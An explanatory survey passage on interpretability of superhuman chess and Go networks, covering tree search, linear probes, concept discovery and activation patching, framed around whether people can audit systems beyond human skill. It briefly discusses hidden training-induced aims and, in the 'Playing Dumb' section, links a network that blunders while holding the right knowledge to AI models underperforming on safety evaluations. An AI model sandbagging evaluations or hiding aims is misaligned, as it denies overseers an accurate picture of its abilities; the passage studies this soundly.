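# Interpretability of superhuman chess and Go networks as a test of auditing beyond human skill

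## How superhuman game networks work and what auditing one would mean

AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero (Leela) are programs that play chess far better than any human. The AI laboratory DeepMind presented AlphaZero in 2017 and trained versions of it for chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Leela is an open-source recreation of the chess version and still competes for first place among chess engines. Each program is built around a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of numbers that an automatic training procedure sets.

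Deep Blue, the IBM machine that defeated world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, judged positions by rules that people had designed, and engines kept to that approach for the next decade, according to the short history in *PAWN* (2026), a paper on the value of chess pieces. A programmer can look up why such an engine prefers one position to another. AlphaZero's judgement is instead spread across the unlabelled numbers in its network. Interpretability research tries to work out from those numbers what a network represents and how it arrives at its output. In chess and Go, that research bears on whether people can audit a system that outplays them when they have no words for part of what it represents.

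### Search and self-play

The network takes a position and produces two outputs. The policy gives each legal move a probability. The value head predicts the result of the game, as a single number in AlphaZero and as separate probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss in Leela.

On top of the network runs Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which explores sequences of moves from the current position and builds a tree of them. For every move in every position of the tree, the program stores the policy's probability for the move, $p$; the number of visits to it so far, $n$; and the average value of everything evaluated below it, $q$. Each round starts at the current position and walks down the tree, taking at every step the move with the highest

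$$\text{score} = q + \frac{c\,p\,\sqrt{n_{\text{all}}}}{n + 1}$$

Here $n_{\text{all}}$ counts the visits to all the moves in that position together, and $c$ sets how much weight exploration gets.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) gives this rule for Leela. The second term is an exploration bonus, which is larger for moves the policy gives a higher probability and shrinks with each visit to the move. With $c = 2$ and 100 visits so far, a move with a prior probability of 0.60, 80 visits and an average value of 0.10 scores about 0.25. A move with a prior of 0.05, four visits and an average value of 0.15 scores 0.35, so the search tries this second move next. If the policy gives a move a probability near zero, its bonus is also near zero, and the search may take very long to try it.

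When the walk reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once. The search then goes back up the path and adds the value head's estimate to the average at every step, reversing the sign at each turn because what is good for one player is bad for the other. The engine scores checkmates and draws by rule exactly, without the network. Once the search budget runs out, the engine plays the move with the most visits.

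Training uses the same search. The program starts with random numbers in its network and learns by playing against itself, without any human games. For each position in the self-play games, training moves the policy toward the share of search visits each move received, and the value head toward the game's final result. As the network improves, it guides the search better, and the search then supplies better targets for the next round. The policy learns to approximate, in one pass through the network, the result of a search that takes hundreds of passes.

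The Leela networks in the interpretability literature learned to imitate search results from existing games, so they did not have to generate their own. The network in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) learned from search results that an earlier model had produced. The newer network in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) learned from a fixed archive from an April 2024 self-play run, in which the engine searched 600 positions per move.

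### Leela's transformer

AlphaZero's network is convolutional, a design from image recognition. Recent Leela networks are transformers, the design used in language models. A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each. Recent Leela networks treat each of the board's 64 squares as a token.

Jenner and colleagues and Sandmann and colleagues both studied T82-768x15x24h, a network with 15 layers and roughly 100 million parameters. Each layer computes 768 numbers, called activations, for every square, and has 24 attention heads that can carry information between any two squares. An extra module adjusts how much each square draws on the others according to the whole position, so that a rook's square, for instance, can draw mainly on squares a rook's move away. The input covers the current position and the seven before it, along with details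 such as castling rights, always from the point of view of the player to move. Jenner and colleagues retrained their copy slightly so that it needed only the current position, because their experiments used altered boards, which have no plausible history.

The last step matters most for what researchers can later read off. From the final activations of each square, the network computes one vector for the square as a starting point, $u$, and another for it as a destination, $v$. The score of moving a piece from square $i$ to square $j$ is the product of the two:

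$$\text{score}(i \to j) = u_i \cdot v_j$$

That yields a table of 64 × 64 scores. The program deletes the illegal moves and converts the rest into probabilities; pawn promotions need an additional mechanism. The score of a knight move from e5 to g6 depends only on the final activations at those two squares. Information from elsewhere on the board must reach one of them first to affect the score, so researchers know where to look for it.

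### Moves, puzzles and ratings

Chess players usually count a turn by White and the reply by Black as one move, but Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a separate move, and "move" has that meaning throughout. In one of their examples, White puts a knight on g6 (the first move), Black's pawn captures it (the second), and White's second turn is checkmate with a rook on h4 (the third).

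That example is a puzzle, a position in which exactly one move wins or keeps the advantage. Lichess, a free chess website, publishes a large database of puzzles that software has extracted from human games. Each comes with its principal variation, the best line of play for both sides. Sandmann and colleagues count a puzzle as solved if the network's top choice matches each of the player's moves in that line, or leads to checkmate.

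Most interpretability experiments on chess networks use puzzles, which have checkable answers but contain unusually many sacrifices and forced sequences. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) trained a strong Leela network further on puzzles alone. Its accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its playing strength fell by about 258 rating points.

Ratings in chess follow the Elo system. A player's expected score against an opponent depends only on the difference between their ratings:

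$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Under the Elo formula, a player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to score 64% of the available game points, and a player rated 400 above is expected to score 91%. The formula doesn't set an absolute level, so a rating has meaning only within the pool of players who produced it. FIDE, the international chess federation, rates over-the-board games and requires a rating of 2500 for its grandmaster title. Lichess rates online games, often a few minutes long, among different players and with a different formula. Miłosz and colleagues write that online ratings are much higher than over-the-board ratings at equal strength. They cite a network without search that was rated 2895 against humans in Lichess blitz and 2299 in a tournament among engines.

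### The network alone and the full program

"Superhuman" describes the network together with its search. The effect of search is clearest when the network is held fixed and only the search varies. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) does this for a small self-play program that runs on a consumer graphics card. The program's Elo rating is 1,658 when it plays the policy's top move and 3,251 when it runs 100,000 searches per move. By the Elo formula, the version without search could expect to score about one point in 9,600 games against the version with it. Returns diminish, though, and the last tenfold increase in search added only 137 Elo points.

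For Leela's network alone, the published figures vary a good deal:

| Network, without tree search | Rating | Measured against | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela bot, slightly smaller than T82 | over 2600 (blitz and rapid) | Lichess | Jenner and colleagues |
| T82 | 2306 bullet, 2099 blitz, 2237 rapid | other bots on Lichess | Sandmann and colleagues |
| T82 | 2268 | tournament of networks | Sandmann and colleagues |
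| Leela-CF, top policy move | 2374 ± 37 | tournament of networks | Monroe and colleagues |
| Leela-CF, best value after each legal move | 2466 ± 36 | tournament of networks | Monroe and colleagues |
| Leela-CF after further self-play | about 17 above the 2374 | tournament of networks | Miłosz and colleagues |

The two Lichess blitz ratings in the table differ by about 500 points, though the networks are similar in size. Part of the gap is probably because Sandmann and colleagues' bot played only other bots and sampled its opening moves from the policy. Neither rating can be converted into a FIDE rating. Jenner and colleagues place the network clearly below the best humans and far above most amateurs.

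Miłosz and colleagues single out Leela-CF, with 191 million parameters, as the strongest network that plays without search. Its higher figure of 2466 isn't quite a single-pass result, since the program evaluates the position after every legal move, about 20 passes on average, and picks the best. They say the 17-point gain from further training is partly luck, because it is the largest among the many configurations they tried. They call these networks masters rather than grandmasters because nobody has tested one at the slow time controls of serious tournaments. Networks of this design are much stronger with search. Monroe and colleagues report that Leela used them with search to win three events of the Top Chess Engine Championship, in fields that included Stockfish, generally considered the strongest engine.

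Most interpretability work studies the network alone in a single pass. Jenner and colleagues left the search out on purpose to see what the network had learned to compute by itself. Their results, like most others of this kind, therefore concern a player whose moves a grandmaster could still correct, which makes them a weaker test of auditing beyond human skill than the word "superhuman" suggests. They are still relevant because the same network supplies every prior and every evaluation in the full program, and it may well evaluate some positions better than people do even though its single-pass play is worse than theirs. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) is an exception to the single-pass approach. It draws on both AlphaZero's network and its search tree because each has its own role in choosing the move.

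### What an audit would try to establish

Auditing a system means examining it before anyone relies on it, to establish what it will do or whether it has a given flaw or aim. Audits vary widely in difficulty.

An auditor might want to predict a network's moves. Anyone with a copy can run the network to find its move in a single position, so the useful task is to predict how it will play in kinds of positions that nobody has tried. High predictive accuracy does not require understanding, however. Monroe and colleagues also trained a network, MAIA-3, that predicts the moves of human players on Lichess with 57.1% accuracy but does not explain why people choose those moves.

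Finding flaws means looking for positions where the network plays badly despite an excellent overall record. A rating averages over many games, so it can hide a rare weakness. Schut and colleagues cite 2022 work suggesting that AlphaZero is vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to the input chosen to cause an error. In chess, an auditor who suspects a flaw can confirm it with a stronger engine, which will show that the move loses.

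Detecting an unintended aim is harder. Leela's search has a harmless analogue, a small optional term that favours shorter wins, which the programmers wrote and documented. Suppose instead that training had left a network with a slight preference for keeping its queen on the board, and that this made it lose one extra game in a thousand. The preference would barely change its win record, and no single move would have to look like a blunder. An auditor would need to find the preference inside the network, or as a statistical pattern over many games. Self-play rewards only the result, so a researcher who wants a known hidden aim to look for would probably have to train one in.

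Success at one of these jobs is weak evidence of success at the others. Someone who predicts 99% of a network's moves can still miss a flaw in the remaining 1%, and confirming a flaw doesn't show whether a gap in knowledge or a preference caused it.

### What humans represent and what machines represent

In the talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, Been Kim, a co-author of two of the main studies of AlphaZero's network, illustrates the underlying difficulty with two overlapping circles. One, H, holds what humans represent, and the other, M, holds what the machine represents. Schut and colleagues use the same picture for concepts, which they define as units of knowledge that help with a task and contain nothing superfluous. Some concepts lie in the overlap, some belong only to humans, and some belong only to the machine (M minus H, in set notation). Their standard example of machine-only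 knowledge is move 37 of a 2016 game in which AlphaGo, a predecessor of AlphaZero, played the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move astonished the commentators. Kim says Go players can perhaps explain it in retrospect, over pages of detail, but still do not know how to generalise it.

Kim argues that unexpected machine behaviour is likely to come from the machine-only region, the concepts that machines have and humans lack. If so, an audit in human vocabulary would miss the causes of the behaviour it most needs to explain. Kim presents this as a plausible expectation and gives no tally of actual failures. Unexpected behaviour could also come from the human-only region. A machine that lacks a concept every club player has would surprise its users too, and people are well placed to spot that failure.

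Superhuman play does not prove that the machine-only region holds much. Schut and colleagues list three possible origins of superhuman ability: computing power, new ways of reasoning with knowledge that people already have, and knowledge that people lack. They set computing power aside and study the other two. But the small self-play program's rating rose from 1,658 to 3,251 through computation alone, with the same network. Researchers therefore have to measure how much lies outside human vocabulary in the network itself, because they cannot infer it from the rating.

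Kim argues for taking the region seriously partly because the opposite assumption has failed before. For years, researchers explained image classifiers with maps of the pixels that supposedly mattered. In 2018 Kim and colleagues replaced a trained network's parameters with random ones, and the maps looked almost the same. People had found the maps convincing because pixels are familiar, but the maps held almost no information about what the network had learned.

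Games let researchers guard against that kind of self-deception. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, point out that earlier networks with human-like concepts had learned from human data, often with categories chosen by people, so the resemblance might have been built in. AlphaZero never saw a human game, so if its network represents king safety, the concept did not come from imitating people. Chess engines also contain formulas for many human concepts, which researchers can use to label thousands of positions. Ratings identify the best human players, so researchers know whom to ask, whereas in medicine, as Kim remarks, good doctors disagree among themselves.

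Access to stronger engines is the greatest convenience in studying game networks, but it also limits the analogy to auditing in other fields. A researcher studying Leela's policy network can always check a move against a far stronger player, either Stockfish or Leela's own search. An auditor of the best system in another field would have no stronger system to check against.

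## Human chess concepts inside the networks

Some chess engines use formulas to score human concepts. Stockfish 8, an engine from 2016, evaluates a position by adding up about a dozen scores for things like material (the value of the pieces on the board), mobility, threats and king safety. These formulas give researchers definite numbers to look for in the activations of a network that learned without them.

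### How a linear probe works

A linear probe is a weighted sum of one layer's activations that predicts a chosen concept. The network itself stays frozen while a fitting procedure adjusts the weights of the sum. Let $c_n$ be the value of the concept in position $n$ and $z_n$ the list of activations that the layer computes for that position. McGrath and colleagues choose the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

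$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(w\cdot z_n + b - c_n\right)^2 + \lambda\left(\lVert w\rVert_1 + |b|\right)$$

over $N$ training positions. The first term is the average squared error. The second is a penalty on the total size of the weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero, so the probe ends up relying on a small share of the 16,384 activations in each of AlphaZero's layers. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For yes-or-no concepts, such as whether the player is in check, the probe also converts the weighted sum into a probability.

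Take king safety as an example. Stockfish scores the shelter around each king and the opponent's attacking chances, and subtracts one side's score from the other's. Suppose a layer had only three activations, and the fitting procedure settled on weights of 0.5, 0 and −0.4, with $b = 0.1$. For four new positions, with invented numbers, the probe would give these estimates:

| Position | Activations | Probe's estimate | Stockfish's score |
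|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 7, 1 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| B | 0, 3, 2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| C | 1, 5, 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| D | 1, 0, 2 | −0.2 | 0.6 |

In position A, for instance, the sum is 0.5 × 2 + 0 × 7 − 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 = 0.7. The penalty has dropped the second activation altogether. The usual measure of success compares the probe's errors with the spread of the true scores around their average, $\bar{c}$:

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_n (c_n - \hat{c}_n)^2}{\sum_n (c_n - \bar{c})^2}$$

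Here $\hat{c}_n$ is the probe's estimate. An $r^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the probe does no better than always guessing the average. In the example, $r^2$ is 1 − 0.70/1.26, or about 0.44. Without position D it would be 0.95. A middling score can therefore come from a probe that is nearly always right but badly wrong about one type of position, so the errors are worth inspecting. For yes-or-no concepts, McGrath and colleagues rescale accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1.

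All these concepts are functions of the board, so the input already contains everything needed to compute them. The network can only rearrange this information until a simple weighted sum can pick out a concept, and a linear probe measures how far that has happened. The main argument for keeping probes simple is that a powerful enough probe could compute king safety from the raw piece positions by itself, so its success would reveal nothing about the network.

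### Human concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues published their study as a preprint in 2021 and in revised form in a journal in 2022. They used Stockfish's scores and 116 concepts they programmed themselves, including forks, pins and many features of the pawn structure. They trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions from a set of 100,000 human games. The network has 20 layers and was trained for a million steps. The researchers fitted a separate probe for every concept at every layer, both in the final network and in versions saved during training. They could then plot when in training and how deep in the network each concept becomes readable.

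They compared the scores with three baselines. A probe on the raw input measures how much a weighted sum can recover without the network. A probe on the untrained network, whose parameters are still random, measures how much can be recovered just because the input is spread over many more numbers. A probe trained on random labels tests whether the method can "find" things that are not there, and it scored zero everywhere. The other two baselines were also low for many concepts, so the later rise in accuracy for those concepts must come from training.

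That rise is large for some complicated concepts. Stockfish's total score for a position is barely readable until about 16,000 training steps, but from 64,000 steps onward the 2021 preprint reports an $r^2$ above 0.75 after ten layers. Accuracy for many other concepts begins to rise at around 32,000 steps. Within the trained network, accuracy usually grows over the early layers and levels off by the tenth. Some of this growth occurs because AlphaZero's convolutions pass information only between neighbouring squares, so the network needs several layers to connect a bishop with a queen at the far end of its diagonal.

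One concept, whether the opponent is threatening checkmate on the next move, keeps becoming more readable all the way through the network. McGrath and colleagues take this as a sign that the network computes consequences of the opponent's possible replies. Later work on Leela tested this idea by intervening on the activations.

The probes recover some features of the pawn structure poorly at every layer, and a few not at all. The penalty on weights may be part of the reason, because it restricts each probe to few activations, which may not be enough to track as many as eight pawns per side. Scores for threats, material and imbalance (a bonus for certain combinations of pieces) peak at an early layer and then fall sharply. The network may discard this information after using it, or the later layers may store it in a form that a weighted sum of activations can't recover.

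A concept can be readable without mattering for the output. To get closer to the output, McGrath and colleagues reversed the regression and predicted the network's value head from human concepts:

$$\hat{v} = \tanh(w \cdot c + b)$$

Now $c$ is a list of human concept scores for the position, and $\tanh$ maps the sum to the value head's range, from −1 to 1. When the list contains only the differences in piece counts, the weights converge after 128,000 steps to close to the values beginners learn, in which a knight or bishop is worth about three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine.

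When the list contains six of Stockfish's broader scores, material and space (control of safe squares in the centre) are the first to get weights that differ reliably from zero, at 2,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility follow after 8,000 steps, and their weights grow substantially only from 32,000. Imbalance gets a small weight at 32,000 steps, which soon returns to about zero. These figures are averages over three training runs. The preprint described space as emerging late, so its place in the order is uncertain, but both versions of the paper put material ahead of king safety, threats and mobility.

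Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007 and a co-author, reached a similar order by watching games. He received 100 games between each pair of successive saved versions and wrote down his impressions before seeing the other results. The version from 32,000 steps beat the one from 16,000 in every game, which Kramnik attributed to the weaker version's crude evaluation of material. The version from 64,000 steps won 79 games against the one from 32,000 and lost one, mainly because it handled king safety better, in his view. This is encouraging for auditing by ordinary human observation, but it comes from early in training, when the weaker player still made mistakes that an expert could name.

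McGrath and colleagues also examined the largest errors of the probe for Stockfish's total score at layer 10 of the fully trained network. These were the worst 0.05%, about 15 of the 30,000 test positions. In 12 of them the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen, usually halfway through a queen trade. Stockfish's formula can ignore such moments because its search automatically continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through, so its network has to account for the coming capture. The researchers arrived at this explanation after seeing the errors, but they say they had tried no other combination of concept, layer and training step. An auditor could use the same procedure to look for positions where a network's evaluation systematically differs from a human formula.

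McGrath and colleagues also probed a second AlphaZero that started from different random numbers. Concepts developed in much the same way in both runs, but opening choices developed differently. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black has two main replies that experts consider about equally good. Across four training runs, the policy gave one of them, the Berlin defence, probabilities of 5.5%, 92.8%, 88.9% and 7.7%. In the two runs where that figure was low, the other reply got 89.2% and 85.8%. Someone who knew that a network represents the usual human concepts could not have predicted from that which reply it prefers.

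### Stockfish's network and Go networks

AlphaZero's representations might be peculiar to its design, so results from other programs are useful. Since version 12, Stockfish has evaluated positions with a small neural network, which immediately added 80 Elo points. For some years the engine also kept its handwritten evaluation formulas. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2023) compared the two on 100,000 positions and found that a weighted sum of the handwritten concepts explained less than half of the variation in the network's scores.

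They also computed a Shapley value for each concept, which is the average amount it adds to $r^2$ over all the combinations of other concepts it could join. King safety contributes 0.086 to the handwritten evaluation and only 0.019 to the network's. (The network's values add up to about 0.75, which is hard to square with "less than half". By either figure, the familiar formulas leave at least a quarter of the network's judgement unexplained.)

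The low figure for king safety seems to arise because the network has its own, better version of the concept, which a probe built on the old handwritten formula captures poorly. Pálsson and Björnsson inspected positions in which the formula and the network disagreed about which side was clearly better. The formula often overrated an immediate attack on the king by a rook or queen, while the network evaluated such attacks more realistically. The network also detected forks, mating attacks and coming pawn promotions without any search. A low probe score can therefore mean either that the network lacks a concept or that it has improved on the human one, and an auditor would draw opposite conclusions from those two cases.

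Go has no equivalent of Stockfish's formulas, and players rely on terms that are hard to define exactly. *Sente*, for example, refers loosely to holding the initiative. Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, used players' own words instead. They collected 9,524 full-size games with 458,182 comments on the moves by volunteer reviewers. Their probes use a network's activations for a position to predict whether the comment on it contains a given word. They tested 30 common Go terms and 60 control words on two networks, a strong amateur-level player trained to imitate human games and ELF OpenGo, which learned through self-play.

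The study scores a probe by the chance that it ranks a position whose comment contains a given word above one whose comment doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5. *Pincer*, an attack on a stone that has approached a corner, scores 0.91 in both networks. *Ko*, a repeating capture, scores 0.80 in the imitation network and 0.86 in the self-taught one. *Cut*, a move that separates two groups of stones, scores about 0.65. Overall, Go terms are more predictable than the control words, and the trained imitation network predicts them better than an untrained copy does. But the control word *opponents* scores 0.85 and 0.89, above most Go terms, probably because it tends to appear alongside some of them.

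Across all the words, the two networks' scores are almost perfectly correlated (0.97), even though the networks learned in such different ways. This may be because both discovered the same abstractions, or because the scores mostly reflect the comments. Reviewers mention a pincer when there is one on the board, but they often leave an obvious threat unmentioned. When Tomlin and colleagues wrote rules to detect simple patterns such as walls and cuts directly, average scores rose from about 0.7 to above 0.95. Comparing layers is more informative, since the early layers represent the rule-based patterns best, while the later layers best predict the reviewers' vocabulary. So in Go, at least, human abstractions do not fade in the later layers.

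### Whether the signal is the concept, and whether the network uses it

McGrath and colleagues concede that a probe can't distinguish a concept from something that reliably accompanies it. Testing on new positions doesn't help if the two still occur together. Changing the board to separate them is also difficult, because the rules of chess link concepts to one another. If a queen shields its own king from a rook, for example, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check. Researchers can alter the activations directly, but this may produce a pattern that never arises in real play, and the later layers may then respond incoherently.

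An untrained network is a sensible control against one kind of error, since it shows what a probe can extract without any learning. It doesn't show whether the network uses the concept. To measure use, Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, retrained Stockfish's network six times, each time leaving out all the training positions that contained one particular concept. Each handicapped version then played 9,000 games against a normally trained one. The loss in playing strength served as a measure of the concept's importance:

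| Concept removed from training | Elo points lost |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 |
| Only one side has both bishops | 21.7 |
| Only one side has both rooks | 11.7 |
| Only one side has both knights | 10.0 |
| One bishop each, on opposite colours | 6.7 |
| Exactly five pawns on dark squares | 1.8 |

The researchers designed the last concept to be irrelevant, and its loss is within the margin of error. Probe accuracy on the normal network correlates with these losses at about 0.7, so it carries some information about importance. But the bishop pair and the knight pair are almost equally readable, and the loss for the bishop pair is twice as large. Subtracting the score of the network that had never seen the concept raised the correlation to 0.92 with a small neural network as the probe, while subtracting the score of an untrained network didn't improve it. All these correlations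 rest on six concepts, and leaving out positions may remove knowledge other than the intended concept. The method also requires retraining the system for every concept, which would rarely be practical for an auditor of a large model.

Linear probes can also miss information that is present. In a separate experiment, Pálsson and Björnsson trained a network to compress a board description of 768 numbers into a layer of 32 and then reconstruct it. The network reconstructed the input with 99.7% accuracy, so the narrow layer must have held nearly all the information. Yet as training went on, a linear probe on that layer became worse at detecting whether White had a queen. A neural-network probe reflected the layer's contents more accurately. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent, especially in a small network that has to pack its information tightly.

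In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) studied an AlphaZero-style program for the board game Hex, combining probes with behavioural tests that check whether the program acts on a concept. They found that during self-play, the search discovers concepts before the network learns to encode them. Probing the network alone at that stage would understate what the full program can do.

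*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest separation between encoding a concept and acting on it. It studies Maia-2, an earlier relative of the MAIA-3 network. Maia-2 predicts how a human player of a given rating would move. The rating is an input, so the network can play like a beginner or an expert with the same parameters. The researchers gathered more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating setting but finds the best move at higher ones. They then probed it for 172 concepts at 11 settings. Average probe accuracy was about 96%, and for a typical concept the standard deviation across settings was only 0.57 percentage points. Probes trained at one setting also worked at the others.

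The architecture favours this result to some extent, because the rating enters only after an initial stage has extracted the features of the board. The later layers therefore start from the same board information at every setting. Jiao and colleagues found stronger evidence when they retrained only the output layer, which holds 8.2% of the parameters, to choose the best move. On new positions at the lowest settings, accuracy rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. Most of the gain remained when they trained that layer only on activations from the highest setting and then applied it at lower ones. The network therefore still held the information needed for the strong move, in nearly the same form as at the highest setting, when it played the blunder. Strengthening internal features related to the concept also raised accuracy, to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for random features.

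For an auditor, a weak move doesn't prove that the network lacks the relevant knowledge. Jiao and colleagues connect this to AI models that underperform on safety evaluations despite having the ability. Finding a concept in the activations also doesn't show that it will influence the move. Sandmann and colleagues avoid part of this problem by measuring preferences, which ties the concept to a choice of move. They take the moves that a given layer would favour and compute how much those moves would change Stockfish's concept scores on average.

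None of these methods finds a concept that nobody thought to include. Most scores level off by the tenth layer, and McGrath and colleagues take this as a sign that the rest of the network either selects the move or computes something outside their list. They also split the activations into components without using human labels, and most of the components in the later layers remained unexplained. In the 2025 journal version of their paper, Schut and colleagues argue that starting from human concepts limits what people can discover in the machine. To address this, they used a method that needs no human labels.

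### Chess960 and the effect of skill

If a network represents a concept in the general form that people use, a probe for it should still work on unfamiliar positions. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting pieces on the back rank and so makes memorised openings useless. The network tested was a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays standard chess at grandmaster level without search, but falls to nearly amateur level at Chess960.

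They used six strategic concepts. The standard positions came from an existing test suite. Experts rated above 2200 selected and labelled 240 positions from Chess960 games, 40 for each concept. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the best of three probing methods, where guessing would score 50%.

| Concept | Standard chess | Trained on standard, tested on Chess960 | Chess960 only |
|---|---|---|---|
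| Pawn advances on the queen's side | 83.3 | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| Pawn advances on the king's side | 84.6 | 75.8 | 68.7 |
| Control of the centre | 77.2 | 72.9 | 74.6 |
| Knight outposts | 83.6 | 72.4 | 72.5 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3 | 71.3 | 65.6 |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7 | 74.6 | 76.5 |

Accuracy also depends on depth. In standard chess it is 70–85% at layers 2 and 5 and declines smoothly to 50–65% at layer 15 of 18. When probes trained on standard chess are tested on Chess960 positions, accuracy drops early and then mostly stays at a lower level. The probe for pawn play in the centre falls from 75% at layer 2 to below 50% at layer 15. Results from probes trained on Chess960 alone vary erratically between layers.

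Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and that its deeper layers drift toward "alien" representations as they optimise for winning. Their evidence is weaker than these conclusions suggest. They describe the drop in concept recognition on Chess960 as 10–20%, but across their three methods and six concepts it ranges from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points and averages 7.6. Each concept has only 40 positions, so misreading one changes the share recognised by 2.5 points.

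They also report no probes on the raw input or on an untrained network. Without those baselines, the drop could come from the probes rather than the network. A probe trained on standard positions may rely on features that often accompany a concept, such as a castled king, and these are rarer in Chess960, even if the network represents the concept equally well in both. One of the three methods may also have been fitted poorly. It reads the activations of all 79 tokens, so it could match the simpler probes by ignoring every token but the one they use, yet it scores only 57–67% on standard chess. The most likely reason is too little data, which would affect the other two methods as well.

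The decline with depth fits part of the AlphaZero results, in which threats, material and imbalance also become harder to decode in later layers. But a decline across the layers of one network can't show that stronger networks are less human than weaker ones. That requires comparing players of different strength, which *Identifying Concepts Used by Human-Like Neural Network Chess Engines* does with networks trained to emulate people at different skill levels. It finds that many concepts become easier to decode as the emulated skill rises. It also finds that simple concepts peak early in the network and complex ones emerge later, much as in Go.

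Maia-2's readability, by contrast, hardly changes with its rating setting. The two results are probably compatible, because a network trained to imitate only weak players gains little from computing what those players overlook, while a single network trained to imitate players of all strengths must compute it to imitate the strong ones.

A network's skill setting can also affect which layers it relies on. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, removed each of the 128 attention heads of a small MAIA-3 network in turn and measured how much the score of a given move changed. As the rating setting rose from 700 to 2500, the average depth of the heads that mattered increased at every step, by between 0.5 and 0.9 of a layer for moves that attack king and queen at once. The shift is modest in a network of eight layers, but a map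 of what each layer does may hold only for the rating setting at which it was made.

The human-imitating networks can't show what happens beyond human skill. AlphaZero's training run is better suited to that, but the evidence is mixed. The network's representation of threats first becomes more like Stockfish's formula and then, as AlphaZero gets stronger, less like it. Stockfish's material score also becomes harder to read from the later layers after 100,000 steps. AlphaZero may have improved on the human formula, as Stockfish's own network seems to have done with king safety, or it may hold the same knowledge in a form that a linear probe can't read. A better handwritten formula would help distinguish these explanations, but Sandmann and colleagues note that Stockfish dropped its handwritten evaluation in 2023, and there is no newer one that people can read.

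## Evidence that a chess network looks ahead

Strong players consider not only features of the current position, such as king safety and material, but also positions that haven't arisen yet, as when they give up a knight because they have seen the checkmate that follows. McGrath and colleagues found a hint of this in AlphaZero, where the threat of checkmate on the next move became easier to detect in the activations all the way through the network. Leela allows a more direct test, because researchers can alter its activations on the squares of a future move and see how this affects its choice of current move.

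### Heuristics, look-ahead and search

A chess network could find a strong move using heuristics, look-ahead or search. A network that uses heuristics scores features of the current board. For example, a knight fork, which attacks two pieces at once, is often good, and a network can recognise one from the position of the pieces without representing what happens next. A network that uses look-ahead represents a continuation, such as a sacrifice, the capture and the checkmate, and chooses the sacrifice because it leads to checkmate. A network that uses search compares several continuations. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), a study of a network that solves a box-pushing puzzle, defines search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the plan with the highest value.

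Leela's tree search looks ahead explicitly, outside the network. Jenner and colleagues investigated whether a single pass through the network also looks ahead along one line of play. They did not test whether it compares different lines.

If a chess network represents the line of play it predicts, an auditor could read that line before anyone relies on the move, and might notice that it omits a strong reply. If the network uses only a collection of heuristics, it has no such line, and the auditor would have to work out which features of the board led to the move.

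### Patching the knight sacrifice

Jenner and colleagues wanted positions that are hard to judge by heuristics. They began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and used a much weaker network (390,000 parameters to Leela's 109 million) to filter out the easy ones. They kept a puzzle only if the weak network gave each of the player's moves in the solution a probability of at most 10% and Leela gave each at least 50%. The weak network also had to give the opponent's first reply at least 50%, so that the line was close to forced. About 22,500 puzzles passed.

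One of them is the earlier example, in which White sacrifices a knight on g6 and gives checkmate with a rook on h4. Activation patching measures how much Leela's choice of the knight move depends on the activations at a particular place:

1. Run Leela on the puzzle and note the probability of the knight move.
2. Make a small change to the board, in this case on h6, that makes the knight move bad. Run Leela on the altered board and save its activations.
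3. Run Leela on the original puzzle again, but at one layer replace the activations for one square, say h4, with the saved ones.
4. Let the remaining layers finish, and see how far the probability of the knight move has fallen.

The researchers repeat this for every square and layer. A large fall means the activations there held information about the original position that the rest of the network needed.

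The result depends on how the board is altered, because a blatant change would affect many parts of the network for reasons unrelated to look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred candidates per puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece to an empty square. They kept candidates that brought Leela's probability for the right move below 10% but hardly lowered the weak network's score for it. Of these, they chose the one that changed the weak network's move probabilities least. The alteration therefore spoils the sacrifice for a reason that a weak player would overlook.

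They measured the damage in log odds. For a move with probability $p$,

$$\text{log odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A probability of 50% corresponds to log odds of 0. If patching lowers that by 1.88, the new odds are $e^{-1.88}$, or about 0.153, and the new probability is 0.153/1.153, or about 13%. A move that starts at a higher probability keeps more of it:

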